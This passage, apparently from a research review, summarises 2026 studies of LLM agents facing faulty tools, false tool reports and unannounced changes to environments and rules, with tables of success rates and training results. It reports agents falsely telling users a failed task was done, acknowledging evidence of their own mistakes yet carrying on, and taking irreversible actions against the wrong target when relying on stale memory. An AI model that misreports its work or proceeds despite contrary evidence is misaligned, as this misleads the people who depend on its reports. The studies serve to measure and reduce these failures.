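The warning had some effect on what the agents wrote, but they still gave the number. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Letting agents give no answer greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but one model still gave them in 59% of runs. Withholding the number reduced wrong answers for every model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, they fell from 70.2% to 0.5%. However, the agents then mostly gave no answer instead of finding the right one.

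*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar problem in longer tasks. In 68 failed runs, evidence of the agent's mistake appeared before the failure became visible. Agents acted on it in only seven of these runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. The sample contains only failures, and agents that used such evidence to correct themselves would often have succeeded, so these figures exaggerate how often agents ignore it.

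In other cases the evidence never reaches the agent, or reaches it too late. In *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an airline's booking tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it had not. The agent treated the change as made in 101 of 141 runs. It had already seen the unchanged reservation in only 17 of those 101 runs, saw it too late in 27, and never saw it in 57.

GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and accepted the false report in one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never looked at the reservation again and accepted the false report in all 30 of its runs. When the researchers removed a cue to reread the reservation, the number of agents that accepted the report rose from 76 to all 115. A small difference in the usual order of steps can therefore determine whether an agent is able to notice that the report is false.

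### Environments that work differently

A lasting change differs from a faulty tool in that everything may still work properly afterwards, but in a new way. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) created such changes for agents that work through a computer's command line. Their system, AGNI, first has GPT-5.5 solve a task and lists the solution's assumptions, such as that the agent can write to a certain folder. It then makes one assumption false, for example by making the folder read-only, without changing the instructions or the grading. It keeps the changed task only if the old solution fails and GPT-5.5 can find another.

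The table gives success rates before and after the change on three sets of tasks.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0%, 74.5% | 93.2%, 71.7% | 88.8%, 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5%, 61.9% | 65.0%, 39.5% | 75.9%, 46.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7%, 74.7% | 83.6%, 58.3% | 73.8%, 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4%, 74.2% | 70.2%, 49.3% | 66.0%, 54.0% |
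| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6%, 29.4% | 52.7%, 17.6% | 28.0%, 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9%, 35.5% | 48.3%, 16.6% | 40.0%, 16.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5%, 23.6% | 32.4%, 10.3% | 21.1%, 6.9% |
| Average | 84.1%, 53.4% | 63.6%, 37.6% | 56.2%, 39.8% |

On average, success rates fell by 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 percentage points after the change. Success on the original tasks did not fully predict success on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini was slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the original Endless Terminals tasks, but 13 points worse on the changed ones. The averages are a poor estimate of the harm from a typical software update, because AGNI searches for changes that make a known solution fail.

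Singh and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 judge how far each agent got in dealing with the change on Endless Terminals.

| Share of runs in which the agent | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something had changed | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the change | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models noticed the change equally often, but Grok-4.20 was much less likely to work out what had changed. Weaker models also tended to retry approaches that had already failed.

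When the instructions stated exactly what had changed, the models regained an average of 71.7% of their lost success, with individual models ranging from 59.2% to 82.1%. So most of the loss came from having to discover the change, and the rest from the difficulty of working around it. The recovery reflects more than noticing, because the instructions also told the agent what the change was before it had made a plan.

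Many of these changes produce obvious signs, such as the error message an agent gets when it tries to write to a read-only folder. Agents encountered the changed part of the environment in more than 90% of runs.

### A rule that changes midway

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai et al., 2026) removed the error messages. In each of 256 episodes, the agent handles a series of cases in a field such as finance or healthcare. For each case, it sees several recorded facts and chooses one of four actions, ranging from mildest to strongest. A hidden rule determines the reward for each action. Midway through the episode, the rule stops depending on one fact and starts depending on another, and the effect of a third reverses. The best action for the same case can therefore change, which makes this a concept shift. At any point, the agent can test the rule by making up a case and seeing the reward for each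 action.

Calibrated accuracy is zero for random choices and 100% for always choosing the best action, with partial credit for actions that are nearly as good. The last column shows how well the agent could say what had changed, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Different probes per episode | Change identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 48 |
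| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 45 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 10 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 13 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 8 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 5 | 6 |

The six models that had learned something about the original rule lost an average of 26.9 points as soon as it changed. By the end of the episode they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

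Wang and colleagues asked the agents to describe the rule just before the change and again at the end. The two descriptions were identical in 36.3% of eligible episodes overall and in 65.6% of those for GPT-6 Luna. Agents were better at noticing that a new fact mattered than at noticing that a familiar fact now had the opposite effect. Reversals are harder to recognise partly because the agent has to get the direction of the effect right both before and after the change.

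The change accounts for only part of the low scores. Without it, accuracy was 6.2 points higher on average, so the agents also had trouble learning the rule. The test removes completed cases from the agent's view, and leaving them visible raised accuracy by 9.4 points. An agent that keeps its records might therefore do better in practice, although Qwen3.8-27B did worse with the old cases visible, possibly because it relied on ones from before the change.

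The four main studies differ in what they test:

| Study | What goes wrong | Does it last? | Is there an error message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | One tool call | No | For three of the four faults |
| Kaynar and colleagues | A tool or its data | For six of the nine faults | Usually |
| Singh and colleagues | An assumption about the environment | Yes | Often |
| Wang and colleagues | A rule the agent has been learning | Yes | No |

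In the study by Singh and colleagues, the agent never sees the original environment, so the change contradicts what the model learned in training about how such systems usually work. In AdaExploreBench, the change contradicts what the agent has learned for itself.

### When earlier success gets in the way

Agents increasingly keep notes on what worked before, which could make a silent change more harmful. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin et al., 2026) tested this with a calendar, a task list and a mail program. An agent completed a task on one version of a service, then received a similar task on another version. In one case, the number for the highest priority changed from 1 to 4. The service still accepted old-style calls without returning an error. The six models tested included GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3.

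When the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, often by a lucky guess. Agents with up-to-date experience always succeeded, while those with outdated experience succeeded in only 23% of tasks.

Outdated experience hurt agents' performance even when the documentation was complete. Agents with experience of any kind looked at the documentation before their first change to the service in at most 6% of runs. Some ignored a new field name in the tool definition they were given. When agents failed, they almost always told the user the task was done.

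A notice that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, told agents exactly what had changed. An instruction to read the documentation raised success to 99% when it was placed next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. When the documentation was incomplete, the same instruction raised success only from 23% to 25%.

Telling agents to read back what the service had stored was more reliable. It raised success from 46% to 91% with complete documentation and from 23% to 69% without it. The agents still made the old call first, but then saw the result and corrected it. This took 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 without it, compared with about three for an agent whose experience was current.

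Stored facts can go out of date, as procedures can. In *When Nothing Announces the Change*, Ren and Zhang (2026) give the example of an agent that repays a friend using a stored payment address after the friend's phone number has passed to someone else. They tested agents on databases that changed between sessions without notice. After the change, the success rate of an agent that reused its stored answers fell from 83% to 18%, while an agent with no memory succeeded 69% of the time. An agent that first checked whether the facts behind its stored answer still held succeeded 71% of the time, at a lower cost than starting afresh. It took one irreversible action against the wrong target, compared with 143 for the agent that reused answers without checking. Ren and Zhang wrote these checks for known types of task. When a language model wrote them, the success rate was 69%.

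Newer models have the same difficulty. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 352 tasks with 26 unannounced changes. When it could keep notes between tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 74.0 out of 100, but only 39.1 on the first task that a change affected. After that task, its notes contained only 25% of the new information they needed, and no model's notes contained more than 38%.

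Partly outdated notes may still have been better than none in this study, since GPT-6.1 Sol averaged only 24.8 without them. Each change left some of the old information valid, whereas Xu and colleagues changed the one detail that mattered. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different sets of tasks.

### More reasoning or better probes?

Reasoning helps in some of these studies, but more reasoning is not always better. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning in writing before each action, false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. When Singh and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its success rate on changed tasks rose from 41.5% to 61.9%. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, succeeding on 74.7% of changed tasks, compared with 70.8% at high effort.

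In Kraishan's study, models with extended reasoning noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their counterparts without it, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally often. Perhaps reasoning helps an agent think of another plan more than it helps the agent doubt a plausible number. But the study compared only three pairs of models, and one of the reasoning models sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran.

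More probing did not help much either. When Wang and colleagues required agents to probe before every batch of cases, the average number of different probes per episode rose from 33.9 to 53.8, but accuracy fell by 2.0 points. The 33.9 figure is exactly the average for the six models other than Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Sol, so this test apparently left out those two, which were the best. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also probed more than either of them and did worse.

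A probe is useful only if the old and new rules give different results for it. In the calendar example, an agent could create a thousand events on 05/05 without detecting the change, because the date is the same whichever number is the month. One event on 03/04 would reveal it.

Repeating an old probe is a simple way to check for such a difference. In AdaExploreBench, a given model tended to identify the change better in episodes where it repeated more of its earlier probes. But agents may stop looking too soon. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro played a grid game whose conditions changed as they played. They gathered most of their information in the first few steps and won at most half of the games.

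Wang and colleagues infer that the quality of probes matters from two results. Forced probing failed, and agents did better when they could keep the completed cases in view. The study did not measure probe quality directly. Keeping those cases also gives the agent more evidence, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of better probes from that of more evidence.

Results from other studies suggest the same. When Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, they noticed no more of the wrong values than without the instruction. When Xu and colleagues told agents to read back the stored result, success roughly doubled or tripled. Kraishan's agents were reconsidering information they already had, whereas reading back the stored result gave Xu's agents new information that depended on the change.

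### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues also used AGNI to produce training tasks for a small model, Qwen3-8B. The table gives its success on the Endless Terminals test, whose tasks did not appear in training. All but one of the trained versions used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards a model for completing tasks.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
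| No further training | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and a changed version of each | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same, with the agent stating the purpose of each step | 64.3% | 37.9% |
| 8,000 ordinary tasks, with another method (ECHO) | 68.7% | 26.3% |

Training on changed tasks nearly tripled success on them without harming performance on the original ones. Requiring the agent to label each step as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying (fourth row) helped further. Rewarding particular patterns of these steps added at most one point, and one such reward lowered success on changed tasks to 25.1%.

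In the last row, however, ECHO achieved almost as much on changed tasks without any training on them, apparently because it made the model better at such tasks in general. Its two scores still differed by 42.4 points, compared with 26.4 for the best model trained on changed tasks.

The gains may be smaller for other kinds of change, because AGNI produced both the training and the test changes. On TB-Lite, which has harder tasks, training on changed tasks raised the success rate after a change only from 2.7% to 5.0%.
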